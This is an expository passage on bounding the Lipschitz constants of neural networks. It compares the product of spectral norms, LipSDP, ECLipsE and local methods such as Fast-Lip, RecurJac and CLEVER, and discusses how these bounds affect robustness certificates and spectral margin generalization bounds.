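Fazlyab and colleagues compare their results with $\|W_K\cdots W_1\|$, the norm of the product of the weight matrices, which they call the naive lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. For a ReLU network, this norm can exceed the Lipschitz constant. In network C, the product of the two weight matrices is 2, but the Lipschitz constant is 1 when the biases are zero.

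LipSDP can never give a bound smaller than the norm of the multiplied weight matrices. The inequalities it uses for the neurons hold for every activation with slopes between 0 and 1, including the identity, which opens all the gates and makes the whole network linear. Any bound derived from these inequalities must therefore hold for the linear network too. The same argument applies to any fixed gates, because a neuron that multiplies its input by a constant between 0 and 1 also satisfies its inequality. So LipSDP's bound is always at least the largest norm obtainable by choosing all the gates freely, which is the quantity SeqLip starts from.

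For the earlier chain of twenty copies of network C with zero biases, LipSDP therefore returns the full product bound, about a million times the true constant. For twenty copies of network B, it lowers the same product bound to 1, which is exact. In the earlier dead-neuron example, where the true constant is 0, it again cannot improve on the product.

The naive lower bound is valid if some input opens every gate or comes arbitrarily close to doing so, as the origin does in a tanh network without biases. The bound can also be far below the true constant, as with the rotated pair from network A, where the bound is 10 and the constant is 50.5.

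This matters for the main experiment in the 2019 paper, which used networks with five hidden layers, trained to more than 97% accuracy on MNIST. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than either SeqLip or Combettes and Pesquet's method, and its bounds were close to the naive lower bound. Fazlyab and colleagues conclude that LipSDP-Neuron's bounds nearly equal the true Lipschitz constants. Their closeness to the naive lower bound shows that no bound based only on the neurons' slope inequalities could be much lower for these networks. But it supports the conclusion about the true constants only if some input comes close to opening all the gates, which is far from certain in trained networks this deep.

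### Sizes and running times

On a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, 82 seconds for 1,500 neurons and 735 seconds for 3,000. Doubling the width from 1,500 to 3,000 multiplied the time by about nine. LipSDP-Layer was faster at every width, but by less than a factor of 2.

For deep networks, Fazlyab and colleagues split the layers into short blocks, solve an SDP for each block and multiply the resulting bounds. For a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons, split into five-layer blocks, this took about 12 minutes with LipSDP-Neuron and 4 minutes with LipSDP-Layer. The blocks can run in parallel, but multiplying their bounds doesn't account for misalignment between consecutive blocks. Splitting after every layer would reproduce the product bound.

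Fazlyab and colleagues also applied this method to a network with 100 hidden layers and random weights, using blocks of six layers. Kuang and colleagues put the looseness of the product bound in this experiment at more than $10^{20}$, which is a factor of about 1.6 per layer if spread evenly.

### Solving one layer at a time

Each layer in LipSDP's large matrix interacts only with its neighbours, and Xu and Sivaranjani, in *ECLipsE* (2024), used this to break the program into small pieces. Suppose one has already found a positive definite matrix $M_{k-1}$ such that

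$$\Delta y_{k-1}^{\top}\,M_{k-1}\,\Delta y_{k-1}\le\|\Delta x\|^2 .$$

This confines the possible changes at layer $k-1$ to an ellipsoid. At the input, $M_0=I$ and the ellipsoid is a ball. For any diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$ of positive multipliers, the next layer's inequalities imply the same statement with

$$M_k=\Lambda_k-\tfrac14\Lambda_kW_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^{\top}\Lambda_k ,$$

as long as $M_k$ is positive definite. After the last hidden layer, the bound on the Lipschitz constant is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W_KM_{K-1}^{-1}W_K^{\top}$. The product bound follows from the same procedure if one replaces each ellipsoid with a ball that contains it.

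Xu and Sivaranjani prove that the large matrix satisfies LipSDP's strict condition exactly when all the small matrices are positive definite, so the factorization loses no accuracy. Choosing the multipliers in order can lose some, because the best choice for one layer depends on all the later ones. At each layer, their algorithm ECLipsE accounts for the next layer's weights by solving a small SDP for the $\Lambda_k$ that minimizes the largest eigenvalue of $W_{k+1}M_k^{-1}W_{k+1}^{\top}$.

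A second algorithm, ECLipsE-Fast, solves no SDP. It gives all neurons in a layer the same multiplier, $\lambda_k=2/s_k$, where $s_k$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^{\top}$. The smallest eigenvalue of $M_k$ is then $1/s_k$. If all its eigenvalues equaled $1/s_k$, each layer would multiply the bound by its spectral norm, giving the product bound. Larger eigenvalues can only lower the bound, so the ECLipsE-Fast bound, and therefore the LipSDP bound, never exceeds the product bound.

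The methods give the following values for the small networks. With a single hidden layer, ECLipsE gives the same value as LipSDP-Neuron.

| Network | Product bound | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Layer | LipSDP-Neuron | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair from network A | 100 | 70.9 | 50.5 | 10 | 10 |
| The same pair, rotated by 45 degrees | 100 | 70.9 | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Network B | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
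| Network C, zero biases | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Network C, biases of 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The formula for $M_k$ also limits how much a method with one multiplier per layer can improve on the product. $M_k$ is positive definite only if $\lambda_k<4/s_k$, so none of its eigenvalues can exceed $4/s_k$. The Lipschitz bound is a square root, so LipSDP-Layer can gain at most a factor of 2 per hidden layer. For ECLipsE-Fast, the eigenvalues cannot exceed $2/s_k$, so the factor is at most $\sqrt2$.

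For Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network with two inputs, where the steepest slope on the grid was 17.1, LipSDP-Layer could not give a bound below 38, and ECLipsE-Fast could not give one below 851. In a plain network with 50 layers, LipSDP-Layer can reduce the product of spectral norms by a factor of at most about $6\times10^{14}$, and ECLipsE-Fast by at most about $2\times10^7$. Both factors are far smaller than the 40 orders of magnitude between the product and the sampled value for ResNet50. LipSDP-Neuron has no such limit, because its gain on network A grows without bound as the 10s are replaced with larger numbers.

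Xu and Sivaranjani tested the algorithms on random networks with 2 to 100 layers. With 80 neurons per layer and a time limit of 15 minutes, LipSDP-Neuron failed at 30 layers and LipSDP-Layer at 50, while the running times of ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast grew linearly with depth. ECLipsE's bounds were very close to those of LipSDP-Neuron wherever both finished, and ECLipsE-Fast's were very close to those of LipSDP-Layer. All of these bounds shrank relative to the product as the networks got deeper.

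On 100-layer networks, ECLipsE-Fast ran faster and gave tighter bounds than LipSDP-Layer applied to blocks of 3, 5 or 10 layers. So solving the layers in order loosened the bound less than splitting the network into blocks.

Width is a more serious obstacle. For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons, Xu and Sivaranjani report that computation scales as $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP, $nm^4$ for ECLipsE and $nm^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. In networks with 50 layers, ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit once the width reached 300, while ECLipsE-Fast took 15.6 seconds at a width of 1,000.

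Other formulas for the multipliers also avoid solving an SDP, since any $\Lambda_k$ that keeps $M_k$ positive definite gives a valid bound. For example, each neuron's multiplier can be 2 divided by the sum of the absolute entries in its row of $W_kM_{k-1}^{-1}W_k^{\top}$. For the unrotated pair from network A, this gives the exact value, 10, while ECLipsE-Fast gives 70.9. Syed and Hu developed a family of closed-form bounds that build on ECLipsE-Fast. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), newer variants of this kind are often tighter than ECLipsE-Fast. The paper also notes that ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth, because it needs only a fixed number of matrices at a time.

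### Other ways to reach larger networks

In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) had already used the sparsity of LipSDP's matrix to split the large constraint into smaller ones, with a method from graph theory. Their program has a setting $\tau$ that controls how many pairs of neurons it couples. Xu and Sivaranjani point out that the bounds are valid only at $\tau=0$, with no coupling. The other settings rely on the inequality that Pauli and colleagues disproved.

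Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) recast LipSDP as an eigenvalue problem that ordinary deep-learning software can solve with less memory. Xu and Sivaranjani ran this method, LipDiff, on two large graphics cards. Its bounds were 10 to 100 times the product of spectral norms on moderately sized networks, and $10^4$ to $10^6$ times the product on networks with 50 layers. These figures come from the developers of a competing method and concern random networks. Still, a bound above the product is useless, since the product takes seconds to compute.

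Another method, LipLT, uses less information than LipSDP but needs only matrix norms. *Provable Bounds on the Hessian of Neural Networks* (2024) describes its main step, called a loop transformation, as an intermediate between the product bound and LipSDP. It splits each activation into a linear part and a remainder, as Combettes and Pesquet do, and with one hidden layer it gives their bound. Carrying the same split through a deeper network leads to a recursion for a bound $m_k$ on the sensitivity of layer $k$ before its activation:

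$$m_k=\frac{\|W_k\cdots W_1\|}{2^{k-1}}+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{\|W_k\cdots W_{j+1}\|}{2^{k-j}}\,m_j .$$

The recursion expands to exactly Combettes and Pesquet's average of $2^{K-1}$ products, but avoids evaluating each one. For 50 layers, it requires computing 1,275 norms instead of about $6\times10^{14}$ products.

Combettes and Pesquet's bound may be more useful than its reputation for slowness suggests. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, it was the most accurate on the smaller random networks, although its running time rose steeply with depth and it failed beyond 20 layers. Fazlyab and colleagues had found LipSDP-Neuron tighter on their trained MNIST networks. The better method therefore seems to depend on the network, and one can compute both bounds and keep the smaller.

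### How much of the gain is diagonal rescaling

Rescaling the hidden neurons doesn't change LipSDP-Neuron's bound, because its multipliers can compensate. The bound also never exceeds the product of layer norms under any scaling, so it lies between the largest norm with freely chosen gates and the product bound after the best diagonal rescaling. Rescaling does affect LipSDP-Layer, as Kuang and colleagues note, so its bound can be much looser for a badly scaled network.

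In Kuang and colleagues' earlier test on an MNIST network, rescaling lowered the product from 26.78 to 21.94, while the SDP method ECLipsE reached 17.88. On a logarithmic scale, which is more natural for a product, rescaling achieved 49% of ECLipsE's reduction. The rest came from misalignment that rescaling cannot remove.

ECLipsE took about nine times as long as rescaling, but this ratio depends partly on the software, because Kuang and colleagues used a general-purpose solver with a very strict tolerance. They expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE.

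The total improvement for this network was only a factor of 1.5. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests on MNIST networks with three layers and 100 to 400 neurons, ECLipsE, ECLipsE-Fast and both versions of LipSDP gave very similar bounds, which suggests that more elaborate programs would not have helped much here. ECLipsE-Fast is therefore the practical choice for shallow networks like these. With two hidden layers, it can improve on the product by at most a factor of 2.

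### Convolutions, sorting activations and biases

Fazlyab and colleagues suggest applying LipSDP to a convolutional network by writing each convolution as an ordinary matrix, but the matrices quickly become impractically large. A layer with 64 channels of 56 by 56 pixels has 200,704 neurons. If LipSDP-Neuron's running time grew with the cube of the width, starting from 735 seconds for 3,000 neurons, this layer would take about seven years. For the same layer, ECLipsE-Fast would have to store a matrix with 40 billion entries, which takes up 160 gigabytes in single precision.

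In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) describe the network as a dynamical system in which layer $k$ is the behaviour at time $k$. They process the layers recursively instead of treating the network as one large matrix problem. Their framework also covers convolutions and nonlinear pooling layers.

Activations that act on several neurons at once need different inequalities. MaxMin, for example, takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller one. Each output depends on two inputs, so the slope restriction for a single neuron does not apply. But MaxMin never increases the distance between two vectors, and it preserves the sum of each pair. Both properties give quadratic conditions on $\Delta z$ and $\Delta y$. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted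 Activations* (2024) extends the program to activations of this type.

Biases are harder to include, because LipSDP describes only how a neuron's input and output change, not where the neuron is on its activation curve. A more detailed description of the activations would help, but it can be very large. *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints For Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2024) derives all the quadratic inequalities that a layer of $n$ ReLUs satisfies. This description consists of $2^n$ conditions, about $10^{30}$ for a layer of 100 neurons.

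*Lipschitz Bounds for Neural Networks Using a Two-Copy Linear Fractional Transformation* (Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler, October 2026) takes another approach, which Kuang and colleagues describe as an exponential-time algorithm built around an SDP and intended to reduce some of the looseness that ordinary SDPs leave. Replacing the global bound with one that holds only for inputs in a known region takes less computation. Within that region, the biases help determine which values each neuron can receive, and many gates can no longer change. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2026) adapts the layer-by-layer method to such regions.

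## Local bounds on a region of inputs

To show that no small change to a photograph can alter its label, one only needs to know how sensitive the network is near that photograph. Many neurons' gates do not switch anywhere inside a small ball around an input, and a bound that treats those gates as constants can be much smaller than any global bound. A local bound also accounts for the biases, which the product bound and LipSDP do not use.

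Like the global constant, the local Lipschitz constant is the largest Jacobian norm in the region, provided the region is convex, as balls and boxes are. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* that the straight line between any two points must stay inside the region. Otherwise the equality can fail. For example, a function that is flat on two separate intervals but rises between them has zero derivative on both, but its Lipschitz constant over the two intervals together is positive because it takes different values on them.

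### Fixing gates and deleting neurons

Most local methods share four steps:

1. Find a range for every neuron's input. For a first-layer neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$, and a Euclidean ball of radius $r$ around $x_0$, the range is $w^{\top}x_0+b\pm r\|w\|$.
2. Mark each gate as open, closed or undecided, as LipBaB does.
3. Delete every neuron whose gate is closed, which removes a row from the weight matrix before it and a column from the one after it.
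4. Bound the Jacobian with the open gates set to 1 and the undecided ones free to take any value from 0 to 1.

The earlier network with first-layer rows $(3,0)$, $(-1,2)$ and $(-1,-2)$ and output weights of 1 is a convenient example. Its Lipschitz constant is 3 and its product bound is 5.74. In the ball of radius 1 around $(0,2)$, the three neurons have these ranges:

| Neuron | Range of its input | Gate |
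|---|---|---|
| $(3,0)$ | −3 to 3 | undecided |
| $(-1,2)$ | 1.76 to 6.24 | open |
| $(-1,-2)$ | −6.24 to −1.76 | closed |

Deleting the third neuron lowers the product bound to 4.61. The gradient is now $g_1(3,0)+g_2(-1,2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the remaining gates. The second gate is open, so $g_2=1$. The gradient's first entry therefore lies between −1 and 2 and its second is exactly 2, which bounds its length by $\sqrt8\approx2.83$. This is the true local constant, and it is smaller than the global one. If both gates were free, the first entry could range from −1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2, and the bound would be $\sqrt{13}\approx3.61$.

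Ranges in later layers are harder to find, because their neurons all depend on the same input and treating them as independent makes the ranges too wide. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, keep track of the dependence with straight lines. If a ReLU's input $z$ ranges from $l<0$ to $u>0$, then

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,z\ \le\ \max(0,z)\ \le\ \frac{u}{u-l}\,(z-l).$$

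Chaining these inequalities bounds every neuron's input above and below by functions that are linear in $x$ (plus a constant), and the maximum and minimum of such functions over a ball have a simple formula. This algorithm is called Fast-Lin.

### Bounding the Jacobian entry by entry

Fast-Lip, from the same paper, uses these ranges to bound each entry of the Jacobian. With one hidden layer, an entry is a sum with one term per neuron. Open neurons contribute fixed amounts. Adding the positive terms of the undecided neurons to these amounts gives the entry's upper limit, and adding the negative ones instead gives its lower limit, as in the example above. For deeper networks, Fast-Lip repeats the calculation layer by layer with a range for every entry. Like LipBaB, it then takes the norm of the matrix of largest absolute values, and it can use any $p$-norm.

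Once every gate is fixed, each range shrinks to a single number. For a single output, the bound then equals the length of the gradient at the centre. With several outputs, discarding the signs can still make a Euclidean bound too large. For example, the matrix with rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, but the matrix of its absolute values has spectral norm 2.

Weng and colleagues compared certified radii on MNIST networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, averaging over 100 test images. A certified radius is roughly the margin divided by the Lipschitz bound, so a smaller bound gives a larger radius. For Euclidean distance, Fast-Lip gave average radii of 0.59 with two layers of weights and 0.27 with three, while the product bound gave 0.40 and 0.10. When they measured changes by the largest coordinate, Fast-Lip's radius was almost ten times the product bound's with two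 layers and well over a hundred times with three. The calculations took about a second or less per image.

Fast-Lin also gives certificates by bounding the scores directly, without a Lipschitz constant. Its Euclidean radii were larger than Fast-Lip's, at 0.63 compared with 0.44. A certificate only needs to limit how far the scores can move from their values at the centre of the ball, without limiting the slope everywhere in the ball as a Lipschitz bound must.

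Fast-Lip weakens quickly with depth because it forgets that the ranges of different entries depend on the same gates. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2018), in *RecurJac*, recover part of that dependence. Suppose an entry is $g_1v_1+g_2v_2$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are undecided gates in one layer and the slopes of the rest of the network are

$$v_1=2+h,\qquad v_2=2-h,$$

with $h$ an undecided gate in a later layer. Bounding $v_1$ and $v_2$ separately gives $3+2=5$. But both are always positive, so the largest value must occur with $g_1=g_2=1$. One can then add the two expressions before bounding them, and the answer is exactly 4. In RecurJac, every undecided gate whose best setting is clear in this way becomes part of a new weight matrix. The result is a shallower network, to which the algorithm applies the same step again.

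Zhang and colleagues tested RecurJac on networks with up to ten layers and as many as 2,048 neurons per layer. For balls that limit the largest change to any input coordinate, its bounds were up to two orders of magnitude smaller than Fast-Lip's. RecurJac took 10.5 seconds on one processor core for the largest network, which was trained on CIFAR images. Running RecurJac through the layers in the opposite direction sometimes gave slightly better bounds, but took between one and five hours for that network.

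If the sign of a slope is unknown, RecurJac falls back on separate ranges. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) shows that RecurJac is a special case of a more general method, which uses linear bounds here too. It treats the backward pass, which computes the Jacobian, much as Fast-Lin treats the forward pass. For an undecided gate $g$ and a slope $v$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$,

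$$\frac{l\,(u-v)}{u-l}\ \le\ gv\ \le\ \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}.$$

If the slopes in the previous example are instead $v_1=2h-1$ and $v_2=1-2h$, each can be anything from −1 to 1, so using their ranges separately gives a bound of 2. Because $v_1$ and $v_2$ cancel, the linear bounds give $\tfrac12(v_1+1)+\tfrac12(v_2+1)=1$, which is exact. The method computes local constants for the largest-coordinate distance, so its results cannot be compared directly with the product of spectral norms.

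### Shrinking the factors of the product

A simpler approach keeps the product of spectral norms but makes its factors smaller. Avant and Morgansen (2020), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions*, find which neurons in a layer can receive a positive input, delete the other neurons' rows from the weight matrix, and take the spectral norm of the remaining matrix. If the inputs lie in a ball of radius $r$ and the first layer's bound is $L_1$, that layer's output stays within $L_1r$ of its value at the centre, so $L_1r$ is the radius of the ball for the next layer, and so on.

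Dividing the path from the centre of the region to its edge into stages lowers the bound further, since fewer neurons can be active close to the centre. Take $f(x)=\max(0,x-1)$ with centre 0 and radius 2. The neuron can become active within this radius, so the trimmed norm is 1. But it is active only in the outer half, so averaging the trimmed norms for the two halves gives $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac12$.

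This is a bound on something slightly different from the local Lipschitz constant. Avant and Morgansen compare every input only with the centre, and the output here indeed moves at most half as far from its central value as the input does. Between the points 1 and 2, however, the slope is 1. Comparison with the centre is enough for a robustness certificate, and Zhang and colleagues use the same idea when they certify with RecurJac. If $L(t)$ bounds the local constant on the ball of radius $t$, the output can move at most

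$$\int_0^r L(t)\,dt$$

from its value at the centre, which is never more than $r\,L(r)$. They approximate the integral from above with 30 intervals.

Avant and Morgansen could apply their method to AlexNet because each layer requires only spectral norms of trimmed matrices. Computing one set of bounds took 72 minutes for AlexNet, 58 seconds for an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network and 2 seconds for a seven-layer MNIST network. The bounds were below the product of spectral norms, especially for small perturbations. But even for a tiny ball, they stay above the Jacobian norm at the centre, because multiplying the trimmed norms still treats neighbouring layers as if they stretch the same direction. Avant and Morgansen expect their bounds to be too conservative for deep networks for a similar reason.

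*Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and Shi, 2021) uses trimmed Euclidean norms during training. Penalizing a loose global bound restricts a network more than necessary and lowers its accuracy, and using a local bound around each training example reduces this problem. The method deletes the weight-matrix rows and columns of every neuron whose output is constant near the example. To make more neurons constant, it also caps the activation at a learned upper threshold, since a neuron above the cap no longer responds to small changes. An extra loss term encourages neurons to become constant.

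Huang and colleagues describe the resulting bound as provably tighter than the global Lipschitz constant. It is tighter than the global product bound, but it can exceed the true global constant. In the three-neuron example, deleting the closed neuron gives a bound of 4.61, while the true global constant is 3.

### Local semidefinite programs

Over all inputs, LipSDP can assume only that a ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1, but on a region these limits can be tighter. If the gate is open throughout the region, both limits are 1 and LipSDP's inequality for the neuron becomes $-(\Delta y-\Delta z)^2\ge0$, which forces $\Delta y=\Delta z$. If the gate is closed throughout, both limits are 0 and $\Delta y=0$. The limits also tighten for smooth activations. For example, a tanh neuron whose input stays between 2 and 3 has a slope of at most about 0.07. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020) used such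 limits to build a local version of LipSDP in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*. When all the gates of a ReLU network are fixed, the program describes a linear map, and its bound is the Jacobian norm at the centre.

One test of the local SDP bound used an MNIST network with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.05 in every pixel. Around one image, the local Euclidean bound was 6.75, while the global SDP bound was 14.38. The local bound certified changes of up to 0.059 per pixel and the global one only 0.028, so only the local bound confirmed the robustness the network was trained for. On a small random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the local SDP bound was also tighter than Fast-Lip and the linear relaxation of LipMIP.

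Xu and Sivaranjani combined local slope limits with their layer-by-layer method. In ECLipsE, a matrix $M_{k-1}$ limits how far the outputs of layer $k-1$ can move. In ECLipsE-Gen-Local, the same matrix also gives the range of each neuron's input in layer $k$. Within a ball of radius $r$, the input to a neuron with weight row $w$ differs from its value at the centre by at most $r\sqrt{wM_{k-1}^{-1}w^{\top}}$. The algorithm uses this range to narrow the neuron's slope limits before choosing the layer's multipliers.

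Their most striking result comes from a random network with five inputs and 30 layers of 128 neurons. Its product bound was $3.07\times10^{10}$, but the Jacobian norm at the centre of the ball was only 0.0015, about 20 trillion times smaller. As they reduced the radius from 5 to 1/3125, the local bounds fell by many orders of magnitude. The most accurate variant dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25, and a variant that was faster to compute did so at 1/125. Both ended up close to the Jacobian norm at the centre, which is the lowest value a valid bound could take, so they were almost tight.

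In another test, on a random network with 60 layers of 120 neurons and a ball of radius 1, the most accurate local bound was more than a billion times smaller than the one from LipSDP-Neuron, partly because LipSDP was split into ten-layer blocks. The gain was much smaller for an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained with a penalty on its Jacobian. The product bound for this network was 236, and the faster variant gave certified radii that were on average 6.1 times those from the product.

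### How the advantage fades with the radius

In the three-neuron example, the second and third gates become undecided once the radius exceeds $4/\sqrt5\approx1.79$. The entrywise bound then jumps from 2.83 to 3.61, its value for the whole plane. The true local constant rises to 3 at the same radius, because the ball now contains inputs at which only the first neuron is active.

The value that a local bound approaches at large radii depends on the method. In Avant and Morgansen's method, each layer's bound returns to its spectral norm, so the overall bound returns to the product. RecurJac's bound approaches a global bound for the worst combination of gates. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, that global bound was still orders of magnitude below the product of the layers' norms for the largest-coordinate distance. In Hashemi and colleagues' tests on random tanh networks, the local SDP bound approached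 the global SDP bound as the region grew.

The bounds can also lose their advantage while the true local constant is still small, because a gate counts as undecided whenever the estimated range of its input includes zero. If a neuron's input is 1 at the centre and its true sensitivity is 10, its gate cannot close within a radius of 0.1. But if the estimated sensitivity is 10,000, a method can prove this only within a radius of 0.0001. These errors grow with depth because each undecided gate widens the estimated ranges in later layers, which leaves more gates undecided. The same feedback probably explains the sharp drops in Xu and Sivaranjani's experiment. Once the ball is small enough for many early gates to be decided, the ranges in later layers shrink and their gates become decided too.

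### Estimates from sampling

Sampling avoids the problem of estimated ranges but does not give an upper bound. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, which computes the gradient of the margin at many random points in a ball. CLEVER records the largest gradient norm in each batch of samples, fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima, and estimates the local constant as the distribution's upper end. Dividing the margin by this estimate gives a robustness score.

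CLEVER's scores can be reasonable. On a small MNIST network, Weng and colleagues computed the exact size of the smallest change that fools the network, which averaged 0.078 per pixel. CLEVER gave 0.043 and Fast-Lip 0.027. But CLEVER's score isn't guaranteed to be below the true value. In some of Jordan and Dimakis's tests, CLEVER underestimated the local Lipschitz constant, which makes a network look more robust than it is.

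Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking means that a network's gradients give little information about how its output changes over larger distances. Suppose a staircase function rises by 1 for every unit of input, but only on steep ramps that cover one millionth of the line. Its slope is a million on the ramps and zero elsewhere. A sample of 512,000 random points has about a 60% chance of missing every ramp, in which case the estimated maximum slope would be zero.

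*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the raw scores, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that occur when a final sigmoid saturates. CLEVER also samples many random points, so it is likely to leave any small region where the gradients are misleading. For defences that insert a non-differentiable step, such as rounding pixel values, the paper proposes a differentiable substitute. These replies address several common forms of masking but not Goodfellow's main objection, because random sampling is not guaranteed to leave the misleading regions, and a network's designer could make the ramps narrower still.

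Nazarov and colleagues sample more heavily in the parts of the region where they have already found steep slopes. On small untrained networks, estimates from 50,000 samples closely matched the exact values from LipMIP. Within a minute, the method could handle networks with eleven hidden layers of 64 neurons, while LipMIP could handle only three such layers. For one MNIST network, LipSDP's bound was at least 356% above the sampled value. The two values are not directly comparable, although Nazarov and colleagues call their estimates an improvement on LipSDP. Their method always returns a lower bound on the constant for a region, whereas LipSDP returns an upper bound for all inputs, so the true local constant lies between them.

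### Which uses need a global constant

A robustness certificate for a known input needs only a local bound, but the bound must hold over the whole certified ball. If $L$ bounds the sensitivity of the margin within radius $R$, the certified radius is the smaller of $R$ and the margin divided by $L$. Suppose the margin is 1, and the bound is 2 within a radius of 0.1 and 4 within a radius of 0.5. The first bound certifies a radius of only 0.1, because it may not hold for inputs farther away, while the second certifies 0.25. Finding the largest certified radius therefore requires trying several values of $R$ for each input.

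A local bound can also be enough for a controller that runs indefinitely. Hashemi and colleagues studied a small ReLU network that steers a simple system with two state variables. They used slope limits that hold while both variables stay between −0.669 and 0.669, and found an ellipse inside that square which the system never leaves once it enters. The local analysis therefore stays valid for as long as the system runs.

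A global bound is more useful when the inputs are unknown in advance or too numerous for separate calculations. With one global constant, certifying any future image takes a single division, and a network trained to be certified this way can in principle certify as much with a global bound as with local ones. Global bounds also suit generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a second network that judges its output. Limiting the second network's Lipschitz constant makes training more stable, and the limit has to hold for images that the generator has not yet produced. Bartlett and colleagues' generalization bound also uses the global product, since new examples may fall outside small balls around the training examples.

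## What the overestimate does to spectral margin bounds

A spectral margin bound limits a classifier's error rate on new examples to the sum of two main terms, one measured on the training examples and one that grows with the product of the layers' spectral norms. The more this product overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant, the looser the bound becomes. Researchers call a bound above 1 vacuous, because an error rate can never exceed 1 anyway.

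### The two bounds

Take a ReLU network with $K$ layers of weights and no biases, and $n$ training examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the new ones. Suppose every input has length at most $B$. For a threshold $\gamma>0$, let $\hat R_\gamma$ be the share of training examples with a margin of at most $\gamma$, which includes all the misclassified ones. The theorem of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* then states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on new examples is at most

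$$\hat R_\gamma+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\ \prod_{k=1}^K\|W_k\|\ \Bigg(\sum_{k=1}^K\Big(\frac{\|W_k-M_k\|_{\rm rows}}{\|W_k\|}\Big)^{2/3}\Bigg)^{3/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

$\tilde O$ hides a constant and logarithmic factors. $\|A\|_{\rm rows}$ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of $A$, where each row holds the incoming weights of one neuron. The reference matrices $M_k$ can be any matrices chosen before training, such as zero or the starting weights. The bracket raised to the power 3/2 is a correction factor, which is small if training moves the weights only slightly away from the reference.

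Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, prove a similar bound by a shorter route:

$$\hat R_\gamma+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2K^2h\ln(Kh)\ \prod_k\|W_k\|^2\ \sum_k\frac{\|W_k\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|^2}+\ln\frac{Kn}{\delta}}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

Here $h$ is the largest number of units in any layer, and $\|W\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of the other bound is always at least as good as theirs, up to logarithmic factors.

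Both bounds divide the product by the margin threshold. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a bound with the margin but without the norms would be invalid. Multiplying the last layer by 1,000 multiplies every margin by 1,000 without changing any predictions, so rescaling could make such a bound arbitrarily small. When the bound includes the norms, their product also grows by a factor of 1,000, which cancels the change in the margins.

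Earlier bounds multiplied the layers' Frobenius norms, which can give a far larger product. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) later improved such a bound, but its bound is still proportional to $B\sqrt K\,\prod_k\|W_k\|_F/\sqrt n$. If every matrix has 100 nonzero singular values, all equal to 1, its spectral norm is 1 and its Frobenius norm is 10. Over ten layers, the product of spectral norms is 1 and the product of Frobenius norms is ten billion.

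### Where the product enters

Both proofs need to know how far the output can move when the weights change. Suppose one replaces $W_k$ by $W_k+U_k$ and leaves the other layers alone. The vector that reaches layer $k$ is at most $B\prod_{j<k}\|W_j\|$ long, so the output of layer $k$ moves by at most $\|U_k\|$ times that length. The later layers then magnify the difference by at most the product of their own norms:

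$$\|\text{change in output}\|\ \le\ \prod_{j>k}\|W_j\|\ \cdot\ \|U_k\|\ \cdot\prod_{j<k}\|W_j\|\ \cdot B\ =\ B\,\prod_{j=1}^K\|W_j\|\ \cdot\frac{\|U_k\|}{\|W_k\|}.$$

If all the layers change at once, each by at most $1/K$ of its norm, the bound is $e$ times the sum of these terms.

Neyshabur and colleagues apply the inequality to random noise in the weights. If a lot of noise moves no score by more than $\gamma/4$, then only rough values of the weights matter, and these can hold less information about the particular training examples. The inequality gives a noise level guaranteed to keep score changes within this limit, and that level falls as the product of spectral norms grows. Bartlett and colleagues instead approximate the infinite set of possible networks by a finite list. The norms of the later layers limit how much an approximation error in one layer can grow. The norms of the earlier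 layers limit the length of the vectors that the layer receives, and therefore how many entries the list needs.

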